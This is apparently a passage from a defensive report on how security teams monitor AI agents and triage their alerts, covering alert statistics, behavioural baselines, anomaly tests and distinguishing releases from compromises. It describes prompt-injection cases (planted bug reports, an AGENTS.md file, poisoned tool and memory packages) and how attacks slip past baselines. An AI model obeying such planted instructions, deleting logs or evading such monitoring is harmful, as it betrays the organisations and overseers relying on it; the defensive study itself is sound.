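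An agent's presence is not enough reason to close an alert. Elastic, a security software company, investigated a Mac on which Claude Code had been running in July 2026. Commands run under the agent sent a username and password to a temporary web address, made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed settings to keep that connection alive after a restart. An attacker might do this to keep control of the machine, but a developer might do it to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere, and the commands did retrieve figures on spending and advertisements. Elastic left both explanations open and advises against closing such alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor started the commands.

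Sometimes an attacker and a legitimate agent are active on the same machine. Huntress's *Codex Red* describes an intrusion in which the user suspected trouble and asked Codex to run security checks and fix the problem. Codex's first attempts failed, and Huntress's analysts then had to separate Codex's commands from the attacker's.

### What zero compromises in 73,000 alerts can show

Finding no compromised agents does not prove that there are none, but it does limit how common they can be among alerts of this kind. If a share *p* of such alerts came from compromised agents, and the alerts were independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in 73,000 would be:

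(1 − p)^73,000

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 73,000, so with 95% confidence, at most about one alert in 24,000 comes from a compromised agent. This assumes that Intezer labelled the alerts correctly.

The alerts were not independent, since one rule at one customer produced more than half of the critical verdicts. If the 73,000 alerts came from 1,000 separate situations, for example, the upper bound would be about one situation in 330. Fishbein does not report the number of situations, so the upper bound of 1 in 24,000 is much too precise.

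The labels are Intezer's own, and Fishbein does not explain how the company sorted so many alerts or how often it made mistakes. Even if it labelled 99.9% of them correctly, about 73 would be wrong, roughly five times the number of real attacks. A hijacked agent that behaved like a busy developer's agent would probably have been labelled as noise. Intezer also benefits commercially from the idea that SOCs receive too many harmless alerts. But security companies have an even more obvious reason to report attacks, which makes Intezer's finding of none by an organisation's own agent somewhat more credible.

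A compromise that raised no alert would not appear in the data. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports an experiment in which researchers at Tenet used fake bug reports to give instructions to coding agents. Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code during a trial that ended on 17 June 2026, within the period of Intezer's study. Tenet warned that firewalls and the usual security software on computers may struggle to catch such an attack. Chris Corde, SentinelOne's chief product officer, similarly said in an interview that conventional tools can't see what happens inside agent platforms (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). SentinelOne and its competitors sell security products, but Tenet's result is hard to dismiss as marketing if the agents did run the code.

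The figures may also not apply to agents that run on a company's servers. A customer service agent reads messages from strangers all day, which gives attackers more chances to insert instructions, but it has little reason to decrypt browser passwords or install Python. Real attacks could therefore make up a larger share of its alerts. Most of the examples from Intezer and Sophos involve rules that detect known attack techniques, while ARMO's scheme relies on deviations from an agent's own baseline. Neither Intezer nor Sophos measured how often a baseline alert was an attack.

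### Other evidence from 2026

A second Sophos dataset contains a much higher proportion of attacks. *Fake AI, real malware* covers 86 cases that the company's monitoring service tagged as involving AI between July 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 34 were real attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off alerts, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Nearly all of the real attacks involved fake versions of AI websites or software. The proportion of attacks is higher than Intezer's 0.02% partly because Sophos counted cases rather than raw alerts.

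In two of the attacks, a malicious software package ran on a customer's computer, and Sophos could not tell whether a person or an agent had installed it. Even if an agent installed the package both times, harmless cases involving developer tools would outnumber these compromises 25 to 2. That margin is still far smaller than Intezer's figures might suggest, and an analyst who received only these cases would be unwise to assume the next one was harmless.

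The most widely quoted figure on agent alerts is harder to use because CrowdStrike has described it in two ways. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) puts detection leads from AI agents at 2.5 times the rate of leads from people. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that leads from agents "grew at" 2.5 times the rate of leads from people, which could be true even if agents still caused only a small share. A blog post by CrowdStrike (2026) supports the first meaning. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) also supports it and dates the figure to the first three months of the year.

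Under either meaning, a lead is only a hint that something may be worth investigating. CrowdStrike handles more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads. It did not publish how many leads from agents turned out to be attacks.

No independent count of outcomes appears to exist for the second half of 2026, only reports of individual incidents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes one that Forever Security made public on 22 October. The company found a file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for an AI coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not determine how the file got into the folder. This was an attempt to compromise an organisation through its own agent, and Intezer had found none in its 73,000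 alerts. In Forever Security's own tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code.

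## Recording and describing an agent's normal behaviour

Even security companies that investigated incidents in 2026 could not always establish who had installed a malicious package or how a hostile file had arrived. An analyst with an alert about an agent faces similar questions and has less time, so they have to rely on records the organisation already keeps.

### The records that triage needs

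| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input and transcript | What the user asked for, and whether an email or web page contained hostile instructions | Whether the agent did what it wrote that it did |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Which tool the agent called, with what values, and what came back | What else the tool did |
| Data read or written | Which tables or files the agent touched, and how many records | Whether the data left the organisation |
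| Credentials used | Which account or key opened each system | Who was acting, if several agents share the key |
| Processes | Which programs the agent started | Why it started them |
| Egress | Where data went, how much, and whether the network refused the connection | The content, if the connection was encrypted |
| Version of model, prompt and tools | Which release was running at the time | Whether the release explains the behaviour |

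The engineer with the 2:14 a.m. alert needs several of these records at once. The engineer can't tell an attack attempt from an active attack without the egress record, and needs the version record to distinguish a benign trigger caused by the previous day's release from any other unknown connection.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now has named fields for AI agents. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name but makes the arguments opt-in, so a company that keeps the defaults may know that an agent called "send_email" but not who received the message. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also lists separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that answered. A program might request "gpt-4" and get "gpt-4-0613", and the company could tell only from the more specific name that the provider had switched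 versions.

Analysts also need to connect log entries. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends that every entry include the time, the agent, the session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, the outcome and a trace ID, which links all the entries from one task. It also advises against logging only errors, which matters for security because a successful theft may not produce any errors.

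The stated reason for a decision is the least reliable of these fields, because the model wrote it and an attacker may have influenced it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend checking what agents report against system logs from independent monitoring. They also point out that tools may run outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors. A tool could therefore send data out without leaving a trace in the agent's own log, though a network log would still show the connection.

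The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to pull their logs and see whether they can reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals. A simple way for a SOC to find gaps is to try this on any ordinary session from last week.

### Official guidance and separate identities

Two sets of official guidance cover these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published the first on 1 May 2026. They ask organisations to monitor everything an agent does, including prompts, tool calls, memory and changes to its permissions, and to use rules or behavioural baselines that raise an alert or pause the agent.

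The same paper recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. Its example is an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

The agencies admit that complete logging is hard, because agents produce long, repetitive records that are difficult to extract useful information from, and they recommend storage-efficient methods. They do not say how long to observe an agent before relying on its baseline, or how large a deviation should raise an alert.

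Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC asks organisations to collect the agent's transcripts and traces, along with access, proxy and network logs from its environment, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Staff should be able to analyse these records both in near real time and afterwards. The logs should be immutable where possible, and the SOC should handle agent activity much as it handles user activity.

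Both documents say that each agent should have its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate paper recommends giving each agent separate cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and denying access to any agent or key not on it.

For example, a billing agent and a support agent might share a database account. The billing agent reads payment details all day, so reading them is normal for that account. If an attacker hijacks the support agent and makes it read payment details, the account's behaviour still looks normal. Even if someone notices the attack, revoking the account also stops the billing agent.

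A separate identity shows whose credentials were used to open a system, but the instructions may have come from someone else. The Five Eyes paper describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then approves payments with the agent's permissions, so the logs look legitimate. Separate identities are also hardest to set up for the coding agents that caused most of the alerts in 2026, because those agents usually run under an employee's account.

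### Four kinds of signal

Hirschberg sorts the contents of a baseline into four categories:

- Tool calls: which tools and outside services the agent uses, in what order, and which ones it uses together.
- Resource use: processor, memory and network load, including the short bursts that are normal when a model handles a difficult request.
- Data access: which tables, files and document collections the agent reads or writes, and how much. An agent that usually reads 50 records an hour and suddenly reads 5,000 may be using the same permission as before.
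- Credentials: which accounts and roles the agent actually uses, out of all those available to it.

All four describe what the agent does, which is usually much less than its permissions allow. Suppose an agent is allowed to read every table in a database but has read only three. Access control will let it open a fourth, so only the baseline can show that its behaviour has changed.

Hirschberg tests a finished baseline by asking whether someone can use it to describe a normal hour of the agent's work. This is a sensible check, but a baseline doesn't need exactly four categories. In *Runtime Intent Drift*, Mandal proposes nine for a product that the security company Aurva is designing. Outside destinations, files and processes each have a separate category, which suits an alert like the one at 2:14 better than recording an unfamiliar domain under tool calls.

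Advice on how long to watch an agent varies. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks. Mandal would accept seven complete days for a category such as destinations if they contain at least 20 relevant events spread over three different hours of the day, but says a week is too short to capture weekly or seasonal patterns. Neither source tests its figure. Even four weeks can miss a report that the agent prepares every quarter.

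### Where to attach the baseline

Many organisations run agents on Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops copies of a program as demand changes. Each copy (a pod) may last only hours. Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, gives the example of a monitoring tool that needs 24 hours to build a baseline for pods that last four hours on average. The tool never finishes the baseline, so for every new pod it produces alerts about behaviour that it treats as new but that earlier pods had already shown.

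The solution in Kubernetes is to attach the baseline to the Deployment, the lasting object that defines the pods the system creates (as distinct from a deployment event, which is a change). A new pod can then inherit weeks of history from its predecessors. Ben Naim's argument that behavioural baselines are a "category error" for agents only rules out baselines for single pods, because ARMO's alternative is also a baseline, kept at the level of the Deployment.

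When a team installs a new model, the pods inherit the Deployment's old baseline, although the new model may choose different tools. The old baseline is still the best one available, but an analyst should know that it describes the previous version. Mandal also keeps separate baselines for separate clusters, because engineers use test systems at odd hours and send them much less traffic than customers send to production systems. An agent on a laptop has no Deployment, so a SOC might instead identify it by the employee's account and the name of the agent program.

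#### Agents with no history

A completely new agent has no baseline to inherit. Mandal's prototype gives no verdict in this case, which is better than guessing, but a SOC still has to decide what to do with the agent's alerts. The SOC could start with a declared list of the tools, data and destinations that the developers expect the agent to need, and flag anything outside it. The list will be incomplete, so many of the early alerts will be benign triggers.

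Other precautions matter more in this period. The Five Eyes paper recommends giving a new agent little access and autonomy at first and adding more in stages. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when people are available to watch. This also helps with triage, because staff are at work when an alert needs immediate investigation.

### Three simple tests

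A baseline becomes useful for alerts once there is a rule for comparing new behaviour with it. Three common rules suit different kinds of data. Figures in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

#### Items the agent has never used

The simplest test flags any item *x* that does not appear in the baseline:

flag *x* if n(*x*) = 0

Here n(*x*) is the number of times *x* occurs in the baseline. If a support agent has used only "search_orders", "read_policy" and "send_reply" for a month, its first call to "export_customers" raises an alert.

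How much this alert means depends on how often the agent does new things anyway. A standard estimate, known as Good–Turing, divides the number of items that occurred exactly once by the total number of observations:

P(next item is new) ≈ n₁ ÷ N

Suppose a research agent made 2,000 outside connections during the baseline period, and 40 of the domains appeared only once. About 2% of its next connections (40 ÷ 2,000) will go to new domains. If each new domain triggers an alert, 500 connections a day could produce nearly ten alerts daily without any attack. If the same agent used the same two credentials throughout, so that no credential appeared only once, a third credential would be much more surprising. The first-seen test therefore works best on signals with few possible values.

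How well a baseline reveals an attack also depends on how much detail it records. Ben Naim describes a support agent that constantly reads from a database and posts the results to an internal dashboard. Hidden instructions make it read a table of personal data and post the contents to an unknown address. If the baseline records only "database read" and "outbound post", the attack looks normal. It looks new only if the baseline also records the table and the address. But too much detail can make normal activity look new. If the baseline includes customer numbers in web addresses, every new customer triggers an alert, so Mandal replaces the numbers with a placeholder before comparing.

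An attacker can also combine familiar items in a new way, such as using a common command to contact a common server that the command has never contacted before. Mandal tested this on artificial data from six simulated workloads over 30 days. A detector that looked at single items caught 1 of 16 such combinations, and one that also recorded which items occurred together caught all 16. The second detector's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 across four runs, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the first. Mandal designed the second detector to find these combinations and created the test cases, so catching all 16 mainly confirms that it worked as intended. Both detectors did poorly on some subtler cases, including moderate spikes in volume.

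#### Distance from the average

For quantities such as records read per hour, a common test measures how far a new value *x* lies from the baseline mean μ, in units of the standard deviation σ:

z = (*x* − μ) ÷ σ

If an agent reads 50 records an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 15, an hour with 80 records is (80 − 50) ÷ 15 = 2 standard deviations above the average, or z = 2. An hour with 5,000 records has z = 330. A typical rule raises an alert above z = 3, and ARMO's escalation rule also uses a limit in standard deviations.

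Bursts of normal activity can make this test miss an attack. Suppose the agent reads about 50 records in most hours but 5,000 during a nightly job. The mean rises to about 256 and the standard deviation to about 989. If an attacker uses the agent to read 3,000 records in an hour at midday, z is only (3,000 − 256) ÷ 989 ≈ 2.8, so there is no alert, even though the agent has read 60 times its usual amount.

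Mandal proposes taking logarithms, then using the median instead of the mean and the median distance from the median instead of the standard deviation. One busy hour barely affects either figure, so the midday theft would stand out. The legitimate job would also stand out every night, unless the SOC compares each hour with the same hour on other days. That leaves less history for each comparison, because two weeks contain only 14 examples of 3 a.m.

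#### Changes in the mix of tools

An agent can change its behaviour considerably while using only familiar tools. Mandal suggests measuring this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions. If P gives each tool's share of calls in the baseline, Q gives its share today, and M is the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The sums run over all tools. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common.

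Suppose an agent normally makes 95% of its calls to a search tool and 5% to an email tool, and today the shares are reversed. M is then 50% for each tool. Each sum equals 0.95 × log₂(1.9) + 0.05 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.71, so the divergence is also 0.71. If the email tool's share had risen only to 15%, the divergence would be about 0.02.

Low divergence values are hard to interpret in small samples. A normal session of ten calls has a 60% chance of containing no emails, which gives a divergence of 0.025, higher than the value for an agent whose emails have tripled. Any limit therefore has to depend on the number of calls. Mandal's prototype compares each session with the usual variation between sessions and allows for more noise in short ones.

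### Alerts that arise by chance

Each test may rarely be wrong, but a SOC runs a great many of them. A company with 200 agents that checks 20 signals for each agent every hour performs:

200 × 20 × 24 = 96,000 tests a day

If the data follow a normal distribution, a healthy signal exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations with probability 0.00135. That produces about 130 alerts a day when nothing has changed. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy nearly three analysts for a full shift.

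Real data often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, meaning extreme values are more common. Under one standard model of such data, Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the same limit gives about 560 chance alerts. For any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most one value in ten can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean, so the company could expect no more than 9,600 chance alerts.

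Raising the limit to 4.26 standard deviations would leave only about one chance alert a day under the normal distribution, but it still leaves about 130 with the heavy-tailed data. It is safer to set the limit from the agent's own past values, for instance by counting how many alerts a proposed limit would have raised last month.

Another option is to wait until two signals deviate in the same hour. This would happen by chance fewer than two times a day across all 200 agents if the 20 signals were independent and normally distributed, but they are not independent. A large download affects network load, data volume and processor use together, so one harmless event can be mistaken for three pieces of evidence. Mandal groups related signals and counts only the strongest in each group. Requiring two signals can also miss an attacker who quietly copies one sensitive file, because this may affect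 only one signal.

### How baselines fail

#### Attacks that become part of normal behaviour

If an attacker already controls an agent when observation begins, the baseline will include the attacker's activity. For an agent with a dozen destinations and two credentials, a developer can review the baseline and remove anything the agent does not need. This is impractical for an agent that browses thousands of websites.

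The same problem can arise later, when the baseline updates itself. AWS recommends rolling updates, weekly for agents that change often and monthly or less often for stable ones, because a baseline fixed on the first day will eventually flag every day as abnormal. But if an agent sends data to an attacker's server and an analyst wrongly closes the alert, the next update will make the server a familiar destination, and the first-seen test will not flag it again.

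Mandal's design prevents this by requiring a reviewer to approve each new item, and it records who approved the item and why. It also keeps old versions of the baseline, so the SOC can return to one from before a break-in. The approvals create more work for reviewers. A reasonable compromise would be to update ordinary volumes automatically and require approval for new destinations, tools and credentials.

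#### Slow change

Automatically updating the baseline for volumes can also hide a gradual attack. Suppose the agent that reads 50 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 15, has its mean updated weekly. An attacker who adds 30 records an hour each week stays at z = 2. After ten weeks the agent reads 350 records an hour, seven times the original amount, and has never triggered an alert. Measured against the original baseline, the last week has z = 20.

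Comparing agents with an older baseline as well would reveal this. Most long-term changes are legitimate, so the comparison belongs in a monthly review rather than a queue of urgent alerts. Ben Naim describes a related attack on agents that keep a memory between sessions. The attacker plants misleading information over days or weeks, and no session looks unusual until a normal request triggers the harmful action.

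#### Missing logs

A faulty sensor can make a busy agent look quiet. In Mandal's design, each category has a status such as "ready", "learning" or "incomplete", so that an analyst does not mistake missing data for normal behaviour. But the first version will not detect when expected activity stops, because the usual causes are idleness and outages. A SOC would need a separate check that its sensors are still sending data, particularly for agents with enough access to switch the sensors off.

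#### The privacy cost of transcripts

Transcripts are the most direct evidence of prompt injection, but they also contain much of what customers and employees typed. OpenTelemetry marks the fields for input and output messages as likely to contain personal data. An older version of the standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any software that records prompts to offer a way to turn recording off, partly for privacy. A company that turns recording off may see that an agent sent data to a stranger but have no record of the email that contained the instruction.

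AWS recommends removing personal data before writing the log, because afterwards everyone with access to the log can see the data. This can also remove evidence. For example, a filter that deletes all email addresses would delete the address to which an agent sent stolen records. Replacing each address with its own consistent code would still show which entries involve the same address, and a separate table with restricted access could let an investigator recover the original.

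How long to keep logs is a similar choice. AWS suggests 30 to 90 days for logs used to investigate incidents and one to seven years for those that regulations require. The attacker in the Illinois database break-in had scanned the network about a month earlier, so a 30-day limit might have erased the record of the scan before anyone needed it. A SOC could delete full transcripts after a few weeks and keep tool names, destinations and record counts for longer, since these reveal less about individuals but still show when an agent first contacted a server.

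## Telling a deployment change from a compromise

When the logs show an agent contacting a server for the first time, the engineer has to find out why. The record of deployment events is the obvious place to start, since a recent release may explain the new connection. In April 2026 Hirschberg combined this check with two others, and in May added another that traces an event backwards and forwards through the logs.

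### Four tests for a deviation

The two articles give four questions to ask:

1. Deployment match: does a recorded change to the agent explain the deviation?
2. Continuity: did the agent's other signals stay as they were?
3. Resource bounds: are processor, memory and network use still within their usual range?
4. Causal chain: does the event link back to an input and forward to an effect?

In the harmless version of the 2:14 a.m. alert, the release notes list the new currency-conversion tool and the domain the agent contacted. The agent used the same credentials and tables as last week and sent only a few hundred bytes. The transcript shows that a customer asked for a price in euros, the agent called the tool, and the reply contained the price.

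Now suppose that after the same release, the agent read a table of home addresses and sent 40 megabytes to another domain. The timing is the same, but neither the table nor the domain appears in the release, so the release doesn't explain the deviation.

Hirschberg also says that the specific change in behaviour has to correspond to a specific change in the agent. An attacker may deliberately strike during a release, and coincidences are common. If a team makes three changes a week at random times, there is about a 35% chance that at least one falls in the 24 hours before an unrelated attack. Hirschberg's list of relevant changes includes a pod restart, but a restart explains little because the new pod normally runs the same program with the same prompt.

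The continuity test looks for changes that the release doesn't explain. A revised prompt can change the order in which an agent calls its tools. If the agent also starts using new credentials and destinations, Hirschberg considers this suspicious even when the prompt revision is legitimate. But a single new tool can bring its own domain and credential, so whether the release explains each change matters more than how many signals changed.

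Resource use is a weaker guide. In one of Hirschberg's examples, a support agent responds 40% more slowly after a model update, but its resource use stays within 15% of the usual range, and the verdict is expected change. Hirschberg also says legitimate updates rarely change resource use dramatically, but gives no data, and replacing a small model with a much larger one might well do so. An attacker who copies one small file will hardly affect resource use.

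To check for a causal chain, the engineer looks for an input that led to the action and an effect that followed from it, all under the same agent identity and in a sensible order. Ordinary work also forms such sequences, as when a customer's question leads to a database read and the read leads to a reply. Hirschberg's claim that anyone who can assemble such a sequence is "looking at an attack" is therefore too strong. The engineer has to read the input and judge whether it contains instructions from someone who had no right to give them, and whether the agent followed those instructions.

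Telling a deployment change from a compromise can be difficult even with a complete transcript. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a small model for finding prompt injection in an agent's logs, lists some difficult cases. An agent may obey the attacker for two steps and then return to its task, carry out the injected instruction only after several harmless steps, or read the instruction and refuse. In the last case, the log contains hostile text but the agent was not compromised.

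### What each type of change can explain

The deployment match is easier to apply if the engineer knows in advance what a change could plausibly do. The table extends Hirschberg's examples to five types of change.

| Change | Deviations it can explain | Deviations it cannot explain alone |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A different choice or order of familiar tools; slower or faster replies; longer output | Access to data that was off limits before; a credential nobody issued |
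| Prompt revision | New tasks; first use of a tool or table that was already available | A permission the agent did not have; a tool nobody installed |
| New or updated tool | Calls to that tool; connections to its documented domain; use of a credential issued for it | Reading unrelated data; connections to domains the tool does not need |
| Permission change | Success where the system used to refuse; first use of the newly allowed data or role | The reason the agent wanted the data; a large transfer to a stranger |
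| New software image | New processes, files and connections that belong to listed components | Connections that no listed component needs; a role nobody granted |

The rows for models and prompts assume that the agent has a fixed set of tools. An agent that can browse the web or write its own programs may connect to almost any destination after a change of model, so the change does little to explain a new destination. The engineer would have to look at what the user asked for.

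A release often contains several changes, so it can explain more of an agent's unusual behaviour than any single row in the table. If a release is labelled only "minor improvements", someone has to look up what it contained before it can be used to explain an alert.

### A new role two hours after a prompt revision

Hirschberg describes a data analysis agent that takes on an access role it has never used before (a role is a set of permissions a program can adopt temporarily). The team had revised the agent's prompt two hours earlier. Hirschberg says this needs investigation because prompt revisions don't normally require new roles, but that it isn't necessarily an incident.

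The investigator can first check whether the agent was already allowed to use the role before the revision. If it was, the prompt may well be the cause. For example, the new version might require regional sales figures from a database that only this role can open. Comparing the old and new prompts would show this in a minute or two.

A prompt could not have given the agent access to a role it was not allowed to use, unless the agent can edit permissions. If it can't, someone else must have changed them. The cloud provider's audit log should show that change as a separate event, including which account made it and when. An approved request for the role would be reassuring, but a change by the agent's own account would be alarming.

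The agent's use of the role is also evidence. Reading the sales table and writing the usual report fits the new prompt, but listing every storage folder in the company does not. The transcript may also show whether the session began with a scheduled report or with a document telling the agent to adopt the role. If the prompt, the permission and the use of the role are consistent, the alert was a benign trigger, regardless of the two-hour gap.

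### Weighing the clues with Bayes' rule

The tests often disagree, and Hirschberg gives no method for combining them beyond treating a deviation that fails the first three as urgent and one that passes them as expected. Bayes' rule provides one. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue in a compromise divided by the probability of seeing it in harmless activity. The analyst multiplies the prior odds by the ratio for each clue:

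odds after the evidence = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ...

Suppose the odds that an alert comes from a compromised agent are 1 to 5,000 before anyone looks at the details. These odds and the percentages below are invented.

| Clue | Share of compromises with it | Share of harmless alerts with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New credential | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Large transfer to a new destination | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
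| A deployment event fits | 10% | 70% | 1/7 |
| No deployment event fits | 90% | 30% | 3 |

An alert with both a new credential and a large transfer has odds of 1/5,000 × 20 × 100 = 0.4. To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds:

- If a deployment event fits, the odds are 0.4 × 1/7 ≈ 0.057, and the probability of a compromise is about 5%.
- If none fits, the odds are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the probability is about 55%.

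The deployment record makes a large difference here, but a 5% chance of theft is still too high for anyone to close the alert unread.

A missing deployment event is weak evidence by itself. It raises the odds of a compromise from 1 in 5,000 to 3 in 5,000, or about 0.06%. Hirschberg calls a new capability with no infrastructure event behind it "the case worth paging someone for". At those odds, a SOC that followed this advice without requiring other evidence would page someone nearly 1,700 times for every compromise.

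#### Clues that arrive together

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, both when the agent is compromised and when it isn't. Multiplying usually overstates the result because clues can share a cause. For example, when a team connects an agent to a new service, the agent may get a new credential and start sending data to a new destination, both for the same harmless reason.

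Suppose that 10% of harmless alerts with a new credential also involve a large transfer to a new destination, compared with 0.5% of all harmless alerts. Once the analyst knows about the credential, the ratio for the transfer is 50% ÷ 10% = 5 instead of 100. With no matching deployment event, the odds are 1/5,000 × 20 × 5 × 3 = 0.06, so the probability falls from 55% to about 6%. The two clues may also occur together more often in attacks, but this matters less because the 50% could at most double.

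The answer also depends on the prior odds. At 1 to 50,000, the 55% becomes about 11%. A SOC could estimate the column for harmless alerts from its own closed cases, but few organisations have seen enough compromised agents to estimate the other. The method is therefore better for ranking alerts and seeing which clues matter than for producing a precise probability.

### When the update is the attack

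A deployment event that matches an alert makes a compromise less likely only if attackers rarely use updates to get in, but they used updates this way repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

#### Two cases from 2025

The postmark-mcp package was a server that let agents send email through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. According to the security company Koi, the developer copied legitimate code from the email company Postmark and published 15 clean versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also dates the change to that version.

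Koi guessed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from that estimated that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, so the real number of victims may have been much lower.

The update would probably have passed all four tests. The team had just installed a new version of an email tool, and the agent kept sending email with the same tool and credentials. One more recipient hardly affects network use. The tool added the recipient after the agent called it, so the agent's log would not contain the address. Koi advises victims to search their email logs instead. A baseline might never have raised an alert.

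Amazon's own release process delivered the other update. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token with too many permissions let an attacker add malicious code to the coding assistant's public source. The build system then included the code in official version 1.84.0, but a syntax error kept it from running. An engineer who checked the deployment record would have found a genuine release from Amazon.

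#### Poisoned updates in 2026

On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of MemOS, which gives agents a memory that lasts between sessions. The packages were published on npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python software, and stole developers' secrets, as Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*. The attacker used a maintainer's GitHub account, according to a Taiwanese news report, *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). The JavaScript version ran when the agent started and each time it recalled a memory, and each recall passed the user's current prompt to the malware.

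The tests would work better here than with postmark-mcp. A memory update can explain new reads and writes of stored memories, but not why the agent's software collects cloud passwords and contacts an unknown domain. An engineer would need to compare the behaviour with the content of the update to notice this, because comparing only the times would lead them to close the alert.

Other attacks followed the same route. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) describes a compromised version of Tensorlake's developer kit from October. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned "skills" (add-ons for AI systems) and added code to steal credentials later.

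These cases do not show what share of compromises arrive in updates, but that share strongly affects how useful the deployment record is. If a deployment event appeared to fit in 50% of compromises instead of 10%, the alert with the new credential and the large transfer would have a 22% probability of being a compromise when an event fits and 40% when none does. The record would then do little to distinguish a compromise from a deployment change.

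### Changes that nobody recorded

The opposite error is to treat a harmless change as an attack because it isn't in the deployment record. Company records often omit changes that other people make.

Some changes in an agent's behavior come from the provider of its hosted model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can update a model's weights, safety policies or servers while customers keep using the same address. It cites a 2025 report in which Anthropic documented three bugs that had affected Claude Sonnet 4's performance. The model name in the logs may show a new version, but not a new safety filter or a fault in the provider's servers. A sudden change in every agent that uses the same model suggests that the provider caused it, since an attacker is more likely to have reached only one agent.

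Outside tools change even more. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of MCP servers had modified 32.5% of their initial tools and dropped another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. When an agent's usual tool stops working, the agent may try another, which can set off an alert even though the agent's owner deployed nothing.

Sometimes an agent behaves differently only because its inputs have changed. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists shifting inputs and updates to searchable documents among the causes of drift, and gives a product launch as an example of a natural shift. After a launch, customers ask new questions, so the agent looks up new things.

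Attackers can also make changes that never reach the deployment record. An npm worm in August 2026 infected more than 400 packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-11558* (2026) reports that the worm added startup commands to the settings folders of Claude Code and the editor VS Code. The malware ran when a developer or a coding agent opened a copy of the project. The change arrived with the project's files, so an analyst would have to check those files as well as the agent's release history.

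### Familiar tools and missing links

A prompt injection can happen without a deployment and may not involve an unusual tool or destination. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes attacks in which a coding assistant read a malicious file with commands such as "find" and "grep". These commands could run without a person's approval, and invisible characters could disguise them. Coding assistants routinely use find and grep, so the commands alone would not stand out.

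The same applies to an agent's approved email tool. Hirschberg describes an agent that emails a summary containing the full results of a database query. The destination is approved, so the useful clues are the amount of data and where it came from. If the agent normally sends two paragraphs and now sends 10,000 rows, the engineer can trace the rows to the query, and the query to the document or message that led to it.

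That works only if the logs cover each step. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that by default an MCP tool returns its answer to the agent but does not report what it did to produce it. The session's log will also lack any instructions that an attacker planted in the agent's memory weeks earlier.

Failing to find a suspicious chain is good evidence against a compromise only when the logs would probably have shown one. Suppose complete logs show a chain in 90% of compromises and appear to show one in 5% of harmless cases. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 10% ÷ 95% ≈ 0.11, which cuts the odds of compromise by a factor of about nine. If gaps in the logs halve the chance of seeing a real chain, to 45%, the ratio is 55% ÷ 95% ≈ 0.58, which cuts the odds by only about 42%.

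### Making the comparison more reliable

#### Complete and signed change records

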